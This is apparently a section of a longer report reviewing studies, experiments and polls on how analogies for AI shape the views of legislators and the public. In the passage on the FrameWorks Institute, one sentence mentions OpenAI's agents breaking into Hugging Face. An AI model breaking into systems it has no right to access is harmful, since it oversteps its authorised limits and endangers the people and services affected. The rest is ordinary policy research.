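### Whether the public leads Congress

Counting messages over several years gives a better idea of who moves first. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Schiff (not the senator behind the MONITOR Act) compared what three groups wrote about AI from January 2017 to December 2019. He collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence.

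Schiff used lists of keywords to detect three frames. The economic frame presents AI as a source of growth and productivity, the ethical frame covers issues like bias, privacy and safety, and the geopolitical frame covers competition with other countries, mainly China. A message could contain more than one frame.

AI was becoming more popular throughout the period, so tweets about it from the public and from Congress would have risen together even if neither group paid attention to the other. Schiff's models therefore account for the trend and momentum in the weekly counts. Schiff uses one set of models to test whether Congress tweeted more than expected in the same weeks as the public did. Another set also includes the newspaper and is used to test whether activity in the previous two weeks helps predict what each group does next.

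The first set gave these results for weeks when public discussion was one standard deviation above normal, or unusually busy but not extraordinary.

| Frame | Normal weekly tweets from Congress | Extra tweets | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Economic | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethical | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Geopolitical | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

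The p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. By that standard, public discussion was linked to more attention from Congress to AI in general and to its economic side, but not to its ethics. Congress's influence on public discussion was tiny, at 2.4 per cent for all AI messages. The second set of models gave similar results, with the public accounting for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

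The result for ethics is only weak evidence against public influence. The estimate is positive, and Congress sent only about two tweets about ethics a week, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect. The gap between the ethical and economic estimates could also be due to chance. Schiff accepts that the public might have had some influence on ethics, and warns against reading any of the results as proof of causation.

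Over the three years, the geopolitical frame grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about a quarter, yet public discussion had almost no effect on it. Members must have picked up the language of a race from somewhere else. Schiff suggests that they may have listened to military and foreign-policy experts. They could also have listened to company leaders or to each other, but his data do not separate those groups.

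For the same reason, the study can't show whether Altman or Amodei influences Congress. Its coverage also ends nearly three years before ChatGPT's release, and it counts frames, which need not contain a historical analogy.

### The spread of the race

Race language has become far more common since then. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (April 2026) describes it as a favourite of Republicans and Democrats who want very different things.

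Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the country "is in an AI arms race with China" while his committee was considering a bill to let the president waive environmental rules for some mineral refineries. Andy Barr, another Republican, used the race to argue for more coal power, and the White House used it to argue against "bureaucratic red tape". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said the administration was giving away America's advantage by letting China buy some AI chips, and promoted his own bill to restrict sales of the most advanced ones.

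The race analogy can be used to justify opposing policies even on chips. Stephan Lang, a former US ambassador for technology policy, told Roll Call that some people want to stop China from developing the technology, while others want China to depend on American products. Amodei's position is close to the first and Huang's is close to the second, and both men could describe their approach as a way to win the race.

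Some people in Washington have noticed the problem. Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, called the phrase commonplace and expressed concern: "We just keep saying it and what strategies do we have?" Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, accepts that the competition is real but says people use the story to "unlock" policies such as preemption and faster construction, which Congress should judge on their merits.

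"Arms race" at least hints at a precedent. The Cold War arms race eventually produced treaties and mutual inspections as well as missiles, so a legislator who took the comparison seriously might ask about an agreement with China. None of the members Roll Call quoted drew that lesson. They applied the urgency of the Cold War to policies on coal, minerals and chips.

AI leaders also do not appear to have started this kind of language, though they may have encouraged it later. Senator Ted Cruz warned about losing AI leadership to China and Russia when opening a hearing as chair in autumn 2016, more than six years before Altman testified.

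A slogan that fits so many policies may help keep an issue bipartisan for a while. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff found in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that AI bills in state legislatures attracted support from both parties while the problem was loosely defined, but that bipartisan support became harder to attract once legislators were arguing about tougher rules.

### A study that could settle more

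A proper test would count historical analogies and record who used each one, when, and why. Leach provides this kind of detail without counts, while Schiff's counts don't cover analogies or company leaders.

Much of the raw material is available. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides records of 32,697 congressional hearings from January 1997 to January 2024, with transcripts for nearly all of them, and identifies the witnesses and members who spoke. Researchers would have to add later hearings, some of which would be missing because the government can take months or even years to publish a transcript. They would also need bills, press releases and floor speeches, along with collections of dated statements by AI leaders, think tanks, academics and journalists.

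The next step is a fixed list of precedents and rules for coding them. A computer can find every mention of the IAEA, but somebody has to decide what each mention means. Three questions would cover most cases:

1. Is the speaker applying the precedent to AI? An official at Oak Ridge may mention the Manhattan Project only because it happened there.
2. Does the speaker accept the comparison? Blumenthal's remark about the IAEA's failures should not count as adoption.
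3. What remedy does the speaker attach to it, if any?

Hiray and colleagues used a workable method for a similar task, measuring attitudes to fossil fuels. Two people independently labelled each of 1,000 sentences, and a third settled disagreements. The team then trained a language model on the resulting labels to classify the rest.

Researchers could then list the first dated use of each precedent by each person. This would quickly rule out some claims of influence, as it did with the genie. For common comparisons, they could also test whether leaders tend to move before legislators, with a model along these lines:

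L(t) = a + b·L(t−1) + c·E(t−1) + d·R(t−1) + e·N(t) + error

L(t) is the number of times legislators use the comparison in month t. E counts uses by company executives, R counts uses by rivals such as scholars and think tanks, and N measures major AI news. If c is clearly above zero, legislators use the comparison more after executives do, even after accounting for legislators' own habits, other speakers and events. Researchers should also test whether executives use the comparison more after legislators do, because executives may be copying legislators.

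The test also needs a comparison phrase: a precedent that legislators apply to AI but executives seldom mention. Car safety might work. Suppose legislators cite the IAEA 5 times in the three months before a chief executive's speech about it and 15 times in the three months after. If references to car safety rise from 20 to 40 over the same period, legislators are talking about AI twice as much. IAEA mentions would then have reached about 10 without the speech, leaving only 5 extra mentions that the speech might explain. Researchers should choose the comparison phrase before looking at the data so they aren't tempted to pick one that gives the answer they want.

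This method would work poorly for rare analogies. Schiff found only 187 tweets from Congress with a geopolitical frame in three years, and references to the IAEA or CERN would be much rarer, so most months would have none. For these analogies, unusual wording and first-use dates would be more informative than the model. Coding remedies matters most, because without it the study would only show that politicians repeat what they hear.

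Even a very good analysis of hearings and policy texts would miss private conversations like the ones Blumenthal and Booker mentioned. An experiment can avoid this problem because the researcher decides who receives a message and when, as in an email experiment with state legislators.

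## What experiments show about comparisons and opinion

Researchers can seldom experiment on legislators, so most of the evidence about comparisons comes from students and paid online participants. In nearly all of these studies, researchers randomly assign each person one of several texts to read, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups' answers can be attributed to the texts.

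### Lessons from the 1930s and after

*Seeing the past in the present* (Gilovich, 1981) reports an early experiment in which 42 political science students gave advice on an invented international crisis. Some read a version with details that recalled the 1930s, such as refugees fleeing in railway boxcars. Others read a version that recalled Vietnam, in which the refugees fled in small boats. Students who read the 1930s details recommended a more forceful response, even though how refugees travel has no bearing on whether to send troops.

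Gilovich also tested people who judged players for a living. The 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches gave invented players higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position.

These samples are very small. An experiment with 42 people can reliably detect only a very large difference, and journals are more likely to publish a small experiment that happens to find one. The students also knew nothing about the crisis beyond what Gilovich told them, whereas most people now have some experience of AI.

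*When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) used real events and much larger samples. In the first two experiments, 132 students, mostly Belgian, and 392 people in Britain read a short account blaming the Second World War on either the harsh Treaty of Versailles of 1919 or the soft Munich Agreement of 1938. They then read a newspaper article, supposedly for a separate study, that described American policy towards Iran's nuclear programme as either conciliatory or uncompromising. Finally, they divided 100 per cent among three things Iran might do, including keeping the programme civilian and building weapons.

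If people carry causes and effects over from one case to another, as Gentner's theory implies, readers of the Munich account should have expected a conciliatory policy to turn out badly, and readers of the Versailles account should have expected the same of a tough policy. On average, readers did not show this pattern in either experiment. It appeared only among people who knew less about Iran and followed the news less closely.

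The third experiment, with 361 people, was about American air strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998. Some participants read that the strikes had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001, and others read that they had prevented something worse. Ghilani and colleagues report that the first group expected Italy's campaign against Islamic State to go worse, but a table in their paper shows the averages reversed. In the fourth experiment, 397 people read that an independence referendum had been either a major or a minor cause of the war in Kosovo. The version they read made no difference to what they expected in Catalonia, which had just held its own referendum.

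Ghilani and colleagues pooled the four experiments, 1,282 people in all, using a standard measure of effect size:

d = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation of the answers

The overall effect was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Among people whose knowledge was one standard deviation below average, it was 0.24. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the matching lesson would give the answer that fits it better 50 per cent of the time with no effect, 52 per cent with an effect of 0.08, and 57 per cent with an effect of 0.24. Under a more cautious calculation, which allows the true effect to vary between experiments, even the larger effect falls just short of statistical significance.

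The lessons changed some people's forecasts a little but not their views on policy. Students in the first experiment approved of the American approach to Iran about equally whichever account they had read. The Kosovo text had no effect on support for investing in Catalonia.

Based on these findings, legislators who are new to AI may be easier to sway with a comparison than those who have worked on it for years, though Ghilani and colleagues point out that well-informed officials have often relied on analogies too. In the third experiment, people who thought the two cases were alike were no more affected by the comparison than people who thought they were different. If this is generally true, convincing an audience that AI is unlike nuclear weapons might not undo the effect of having heard the comparison.

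### Crime as a beast or a virus

Experiments on metaphors, which don't refer to a past event, have found larger effects and prompted a longer debate. In *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), participants read a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was a beast and half that it was a virus, with the same crime figures. In three of the five experiments, participants suggested what the city should do, and the researchers sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and prisons, and social reform, such as better schools and jobs. In the other two, participants chose which of four subjects to investigate.

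| Where the word appeared | Task | Answers counted | Enforcement, beast | Enforcement, virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout, with vivid verbs | Suggest a solution | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| Once, in the first sentence | Suggest a solution | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| In a vocabulary question beforehand | Suggest a solution | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| Once, in the first sentence | Choose what to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
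| Once, in the last sentence | Choose what to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |

A difference of a few words produced a gap of 17 or 18 percentage points, which Thibodeau and Boroditsky note was larger than the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The words had no effect in the vocabulary question, so people were not simply responding to having "beast" or "virus" in mind. The metaphor also had no effect when it came at the end of the paragraph. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think an early metaphor shapes how people understand the facts that follow.

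In the first experiment, only 3 per cent of participants identified the metaphor as the part of the text that had influenced them most, and nearly everyone else pointed to the statistics. The two researchers later reported, in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, that the metaphors influenced even people who could not remember them. Asking legislators where they got their ideas may therefore miss the influence of a metaphor.

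In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) could not reproduce the effect. They worked from a later version of the study, in which people chose from five policies instead of suggesting their own. They added a neutral text that called crime "a problem", and versions without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have reinforced the metaphor. They ran one experiment with 253 people in the Netherlands and three in the United States, with 259, 252 and 1,026 people. The first three experiments were too small to rule out a slight effect, so the researchers made the last one large enough to detect it.

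Participants ranked the policies, and Steen and colleagues counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement. The averages in the largest experiment were:

- beast: 1.05
- virus: 1.09
- problem: 1.10

The differences are tiny, and the beast group has the lowest score when it should have the highest. Reading about crime seemed to affect the scores, whatever the wording. In the two experiments that asked about policies before and after the text, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in one and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the other. Part of that increase would be reasonable anyway, because the first question was about large cities in general and the second was about a city where crime was soaring.

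In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) attributed the conflicting results to one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, people's average rating of these programmes had fallen from 59 to 37 by 2014. When they counted neighbourhood watch as reform, the effect appeared both in a new experiment with 526 people and in the data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment.

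A result that depends on how researchers classify one answer out of five is fragile, especially if they reclassify it after seeing the data. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the effect again in an experiment with 521 people that left out neighbourhood watch and offered only street patrols or better education. The metaphor probably affects people's choices, at least when they must choose between two clearly opposed policies, but there is little reason to expect an 18-point effect every time.

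The reply also reports a simpler, more direct test of whether comparisons imply remedies. Thibodeau and Boroditsky told 242 people that one official called crime a virus and another called it a beast, then asked which policy each official probably supported. People tended to match patrols and prison sentences to the beast, and jobs, schools and neighbourhood watch to the virus. So people can often tell which remedy a comparison suggests, whether or not they want it themselves.

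*Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) cites three reviews of many such experiments. All three found that metaphors are slightly more persuasive than plain wording on average, though results vary a great deal. The review most relevant to politics, *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis), covers experiments from 2000 to 2017. It excludes the original crime study because that study had no version in plain wording, but includes the four experiments by Steen and colleagues.

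That choice suits their purpose, but it means that the small average and the 18-point gap measure different things. Brugman and colleagues wanted to know whether a metaphor persuades people better than plain language does. Thibodeau and Boroditsky compared one metaphor with another, which is closer to the situation of a legislator who hears Amodei compare AI with nuclear weapons and Huang compare it with electricity.

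A comparison can also help a speaker without changing how anyone thinks about the subject. Ahrens and colleagues had 331 people read an article that called for UN troops in an invented war. One version used fresh metaphors, such as saying that the whole region would be "entangled" in the war, where another said "involved". Readers rated the version with fresh metaphors higher for qualities such as clarity and accuracy (5.63 against 5.28 on a seven-point scale), and people who thought better of the article tended to think better of the policy. Two further experiments with a shorter article, on 301 and 608 people, also found an indirect effect on views of the policy, this time through readers noticing that the metaphors were new and enjoying the text more. An AI leader who uses fresh metaphors may gain support in the same way.

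### Messages about AI

Experiments on AI have mostly compared positive messages with negative ones. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) used a nationally representative survey to test two one-sentence messages. People who saw the "social progress" message read that AI could make them safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Those who saw the "Pandora's box" message read that it would disrupt lives and might end humanity. Support for developing AI was 58 per cent among people who saw neither message, 59 per cent among those who read the hopeful one and 55 per cent among those who read the frightening one. Pictures of virtual assistants, household robots or menacing film robots made no difference by themselves, but they did alter the effect of the messages.

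Neither sentence compared AI with anything. "Pandora's box" was the researchers' own label for the second one, which did not mention the myth.

A larger American survey experiment in May 2024 used mock news articles of just over 400 words. One group read about how AI would improve medicine, work, public safety and education, and another read about the harm it might do there. A third group read only a short definition of AI. The table shows the difference between each of the first two groups and the third, in points on a seven-point scale.

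| Opinion | After the article on benefits | After the article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have good effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No reduction | +0.21 |
| Belief that science solves problems | No clear change | −0.22 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

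The published account gives the same figures, +0.24 and −0.67, for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may have been copied by mistake.

The article on risks had about two to three times as much effect as the article on benefits, and only the article on risks changed opinions about regulation. This suggests that hopeful messages may do little to reduce the demand for rules. But the survey measured only how important respondents thought federal regulation was, so someone who wants a licensing agency and someone who wants a small change to consumer law could give the same answer.

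The survey also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but it had no equivalent rule for the group that read no article. That group had 1,330 people, compared with 829 and 877 in the two article groups. Those who remained in the article groups may have been more patient or more interested in AI than other participants, which could distort the figures in the table. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because the same rule applied to both groups of readers.

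This experiment didn't test a historical analogy either. Each article combined several arguments, so nobody can tell which of them changed people's minds.

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which advises campaigners on how to talk about AI, does include comparisons. The research involved 8,255 people, 7,867 of whom took part in three online survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. The surveys ended before Altman asked the Senate for an agency like the IAEA.

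The surveys tested 32 short messages, none of which was a historical analogy. Some compared AI to an amplifier that makes society's biases louder, or to an echo that repeats them. Others appealed to values such as justice, or blamed large companies for rigging the system.

The effects were modest. The echo message alone raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75 per cent compared with people who read nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A version that added a point about powerful people controlling AI raised it by 6.5 per cent. Belief that AI is unbiased fell by about 4 per cent among people who read the amplifier message.

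Chance could account for some of these results as well. Each message went to around 225 people, and the surveys had at least five groups of questions:

- 32 messages × 5 groups of questions = 160 comparisons
- 160 × 0.05 = 8 comparisons that would pass the usual test even if no message had any effect

The surveys also asked about particular policies, such as letting people sue AI companies and creating a federal commission to regulate AI. However, of the charts the FrameWorks Institute uses to support its advice, none shows support for policies; they cover only beliefs. The best evidence on remedies comes from the interviews. The institute reports that people who heard the amplifier comparison suggested more government regulation, better training for programmers and notices on AI that uses biased information.

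The institute also found that some people in its interviews and focus groups who feared an AI takeover seemed reassured by a statement that AI is not conscious. Messages can therefore reassure people without giving them a good reason to feel safer, since OpenAI's agents did not have to be conscious to break into Hugging Face.

### Emails to state legislators

Daniel Schiff, who compared tweets from Congress and the public, also ran an experiment on state legislators with Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly every one in the country. Each office received one of six versions at random. Two told a story, two offered expert information, and two only introduced the think tank. In each pair, one version emphasised economic and international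 competition and the other emphasised ethics.

One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a mistake by facial recognition software. All the emails invited legislators to an online seminar on AI. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the material, clicked to register for the seminar or attended it.

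Compared with the plain introduction, expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. The difference is small, and Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories work as well as expert information. Legislators responded equally to the economic and ethical versions, whichever party they belonged to.

Those percentages are relative increases, so their practical meaning depends on how many offices responded to the plain introduction. Neither the abstract nor Schiff and Schiff's summary for a London School of Economics blog gives that number, so the table uses three hypothetical starting rates.

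| Response to the plain introduction | With expert information | With a story | Extra offices per 1,000 from a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 7 |
| 5% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 17 |
| 10% | 12.8% | 13.4% | 34 |

If 5 per cent of offices responded to the plain introduction, a story would get fewer than two more offices in every hundred to click on something. That could still be worthwhile for a think tank, because emails cost almost nothing.

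The plain email linked to the think tank's website, while the others linked to a story or a fact sheet. So part of the increase may have come from offering something more interesting to read, rather than from how the email presented AI.

A click shows that a legislator, or more likely an assistant, was briefly curious. Schiff and Schiff wanted to study how issues get attention, and clicks are a sensible measure of that, but they can't show whether anyone later voted for a bill, sponsored one or supported a particular remedy.

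Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to respond. This fits Ghilani and colleagues' finding that less knowledgeable people rely more on a comparison, but legislators may simply read about subjects they haven't dealt with yet. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also responded more, probably because they had people available to read the email.

The experiment took place about a year before ChatGPT's release, when few state legislators had a settled opinion on AI. Its stories were about a foreign rival and a wrongful arrest, and the published examples do not include a historical precedent. A nonpartisan think tank with no product to sell sent the emails. An email from OpenAI or Nvidia might have interested legislators more, or it might have looked like lobbying.

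### The comparisons nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to hear AI compared with nuclear weapons, electricity or the internet and then asked which remedy they wanted. Nor does anyone seem to have tested whether a comparison has more effect when it comes from the head of an AI company. The experiments on real historical analogies were about war and terrorism, and the experiments on AI used other kinds of messages. Anyone who claims that Altman's or Huang's analogies have changed public opinion therefore has to combine evidence from these two sets of experiments.

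The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Four groups could read the same short description of AI, with a sentence added for three of them comparing AI to nuclear technology, electricity or the early internet, a different one for each group. Researchers would then ask all four groups about specific policies, such as international inspectors, licences for developers, a ban on selling chips to China, or rules only for particular uses of AI.

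It would need a large sample. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size d, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

people per group = 2 × (2.8 ÷ d)²

- If d = 0.24, each group needs about 270 people.
- If d = 0.08, each group needs about 2,450 people.

With four groups, the smaller effect would require nearly 10,000 people. A survey of 1,000 that found no difference would say very little.

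Choosing the comparisons is harder. Thibodeau and Boroditsky objected to using "crime is a problem" as a neutral version because it differs from "crime is a beast" in vividness and in how much it excites people, as well as in being literal. The same difficulty would arise with AI, since nuclear weapons are much more frightening than electricity. If the nuclear group wanted stricter rules, fear alone might explain it, rather than the history of the IAEA. The researchers could add an equally alarming comparison that suggests a different remedy. An engineered virus might work, because it brings to mind laboratory safety rules and vaccines.

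Researchers could also attribute the same words to a chief executive, a professor or a senator. People tend to trust speakers who argue against their own interests. That might help Amodei when he asks for rules on his own company, unless listeners suspect a commercial motive. Huang's electricity comparison might become somewhat less persuasive once people learn that he sells the chips.

Nearly all the experiments described here measured opinions within minutes of a single reading. Effects like these often fade, so a comparison that changes opinions may have no effect on a vote months later. In 2006, political scientists persuaded Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas to randomize when and where some of its television advertisements ran. The advertisements clearly increased support for Perry, but most of the increase disappeared within about a week.

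Repetition could instead strengthen a comparison's effect. In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's fourth experiment, people who read that crime was a beast were more likely to want information about police and prisons. Someone who keeps looking for evidence that fits a comparison may become more attached to it over time, though nobody has followed participants long enough to see whether this happens with AI. By 2026 most people, including those in any control group, have already heard AI compared with several things. An experiment now would measure the effect of hearing a familiar comparison again, which is probably smaller than the effect of hearing it for the first time.

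Outside experiments, people also hear opposing arguments. The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found that when people heard two competing frames together, they tended to rely on the values they already held. A nuclear comparison might have a clear effect by itself and almost none beside an electricity comparison. The ten precedents raised at the May 2023 Senate hearing all came up in one session, and the next speaker often objected. An experiment in which each person reads a single comparison therefore probably exaggerates the effect one comparison can have in Congress.

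## What surveys show about public and policymaker views

In an experiment, the researcher chooses which comparison people read, so finding out which comparisons they already have in mind requires asking them. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed a large sample of Americans about this, starting in the month Altman asked the Senate for an agency like the IAEA.

### The public's own comparisons

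The researchers recruited 12,933 people, about 1,000 a month, between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Technical problems left four of the sixteen months without data. Each person read a question about the best metaphor for how AI works, then completed the sentence "AI is like ... because ...".

After the researchers had removed unusable answers, including 276 that looked too much like ChatGPT's own, they had 11,790 left. A computer program grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups by hand until they had 20. These were the six largest:

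| AI is like a ... | Answers | Share | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 1,233 | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 1,187 | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 1,029 | 9% | Down |
| Assistant | 941 | 8% | Up |
| Robot | 886 | 8% | Up |
| Computer | 858 | 7% | Down |

The smaller groups include genies, children, pets, gods and thieves. None of the 20 groups corresponds to the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the IAEA, CERN, electricity or the early internet. The closest has 581 answers describing AI as a force that will shape the future, including one from a person who recalled how smartphones took over. Someone else compared AI to a car engine because you get out what you put in, which is a different point from Ng's electric motor analogy.

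Even if all 581 of those answers were historical analogies, along with the 1,161 that the researchers could not place in any group, the share would be modest:

- (581 + 1,161) ÷ 11,790 ≈ 15 per cent

The real share is probably much lower, although some historical analogies could be sitting in the other groups.

This is partly due to the wording of the question. People who are asked how AI works will naturally describe a machine or a helper rather than an institution like the IAEA. The study is therefore good evidence that Americans don't first think of leaders' precedents when they picture AI, but weak evidence of what they would think of if a senator proposed an AI law.

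Cheng and colleagues also measured how often the comparisons treated AI like a person. They used a language model to judge whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counts as treating it like a person. The share of such comparisons rose by 34 per cent over the period. The warmth of the language rose by 41 per cent, while the competence it implied fell by 8 per cent.

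AI companies sell chatbots as assistants, and many people first tried one during those months. These products may well have changed these comparisons more than anything the companies' leaders told legislators. The study can't confirm this because it surveyed different people each month and, as Cheng and colleagues say, cannot establish causes.

The metaphors people chose also predicted their attitudes only weakly. Demographic details and use of AI tools explained 12 per cent of the variation in how much people trusted AI, and adding their choice among the 20 metaphors explained only 3 percentage points more.

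### Polls that mention earlier technologies

Pollsters seldom ask people to compare AI with a particular precedent, and the closest examples come from 2025. In June of that year, Gallup asked Americans to choose between two descriptions of AI. Forty-nine per cent chose "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use for their benefit. Another 49 per cent said AI was very different from what came before and threatened to harm people and society.

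The result is hard to interpret because the two answers combine novelty with danger. Neither answer suits someone who thinks AI is unprecedented and wonderful, or someone who compares it to nuclear weapons and so thinks an earlier technology was dangerous too.

The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, asked 2,301 adults that August to rank AI's importance against past inventions. According to Mordi, most rated it as important as the smartphone. A significant number compared it to electricity or the steam engine, and others to the digital camera. If people have these rankings in mind when they accept a comparison with past technology, Huang's claim that AI is like electricity gives AI more importance than most of the public would.

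A poll in spring 2023 asked Americans for the most likely cause of human extinction. It estimated that 42 per cent would say nuclear war and only 4 per cent AI. People have become more fearful of AI since then, but the poll suggests that most people saw the two dangers as very different when OpenAI's leaders first proposed an inspectorate.

All three polls asked about importance or danger, and none asked which remedy people wanted.

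### Who should run advanced AI

In March and April 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 2,000 US adults and asked more directly about institutions. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports the results, weighted to match the population.

Respondents first rated, out of 10, how important it is that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, those that rival or exceed human abilities. Seventy-eight per cent gave a 6 or higher, and 48 per cent gave a 10. The wording probably raised the scores, because few people would object to a "responsible entity" watching over something as capable as a human. Still, nearly half of respondents choosing the maximum is a strong result.

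RAND then asked people whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. They could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose a named arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

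Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion, but it could equally express distrust of both governments and companies. The difference matters to anyone designing an institution, because a good proposal might win over people who are undecided, while people who distrust both would probably reject it.

The respondents who liked partnerships were not indifferent to national rivalry. Seventy-two per cent of the sample rated US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Since 78 per cent rated oversight that highly, at least half the sample must have done both:

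- 78 + 72 − 100 = 50 per cent

In a statistical model, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23 per cent for each extra point of importance that a person gave to monitoring. Someone who answered 10 would have almost three times the odds of an otherwise similar person who answered 5. People who were strongly concerned about Chinese leadership were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but this concern had no clear link with choosing a multinational partnership.

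This result is modest encouragement for people who want an international body for AI. It favors those who prefer CERN as a model over the IAEA, because RAND asked who should operate the systems, which is closer to CERN's job than to the IAEA's. The researchers mention both bodies when discussing proposals, but respondents saw neither name, and some may have taken "multinational partnership" to mean a group of large companies.

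The question also did not mention any costs. An American who supports a multinational partnership might be imagining one with Britain and Japan, and might feel differently about Chinese inspectors in a Texas data centre. A fair test of support for an IAEA for AI would describe the inspections, name the participating countries and state that American companies would have to admit the inspectors.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, asked Americans who should determine how it develops. International scientific organisations came top, followed by national regulators, independent scientific organisations and then AI companies. The institute has an interest in this result, but RAND's survey, which asked a different question, also found goodwill towards international bodies. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach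 to AI development over a rapid one meant to stay ahead of countries like China, but they did not agree on who should regulate it (Balara, 2025).

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys of politicians are much rarer. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) draws on two surveys of elected officials from counties, towns and townships. A polling nonprofit questioned 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

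| "AI should be regulated by the government" | Agreed in 2022 | Agreed in 2023 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% | 18 |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | 9 |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | 25 |

An 18-point rise in a year is large, and far more than chance would produce with samples of this size. The rise was larger among Republicans, but the difference between the parties was not statistically significant.

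Officials' support for specific policies did not change significantly. This could mean that they had accepted the general idea of regulation without deciding what it should involve. But the survey was much worse at detecting changes in specific policies, because each official saw only five of the fifteen on the list. That left about 175 answers per policy in 2022 and 168 in 2023. The margin of error on a change between the two is roughly:

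- 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 175 + 0.25 ÷ 168) ≈ 11 percentage points

The researchers could not have distinguished a ten-point rise in support for a policy from chance. The fifteen policies, which ranged from data privacy rules to a tax on robots, also did not include an international inspectorate, a licence for developers or a crash project. The survey therefore cannot show whether officials had adopted any of the leaders' remedies.

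Their expectations of particular effects, such as job losses and surveillance, also changed little. However, the share with a negative view of AI's overall effect up to 2100 rose from 35 to 55 per cent. That question was also part of a separate experiment within the survey, so it measures change less reliably than the question on regulation.

ChatGPT could explain the growing support for regulation, but so could Altman's Senate testimony, which took place in the month the second survey began. An official who answered in June might have been reacting to the product, the hearing or the heavy news coverage of both. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences. They also surveyed a new sample each time, so they can't identify anyone who changed their mind.

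More than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 per cent thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Members of Congress may be quite different, since they have staff, hearings and regular visits from AI executives.

### Pace and trust in 2026

By September 2026, the public and the heads of the largest AI companies seemed to agree that AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, taken about two weeks after Amodei called for slower development. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control,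 while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

Most people held this view before the leaders' appeal. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll in May thought AI was developing too fast. It is therefore hard to credit Amodei's September essay with creating this majority. The drop from 71 to 64 per cent does not show that opinion softened, because different pollsters asked different people.

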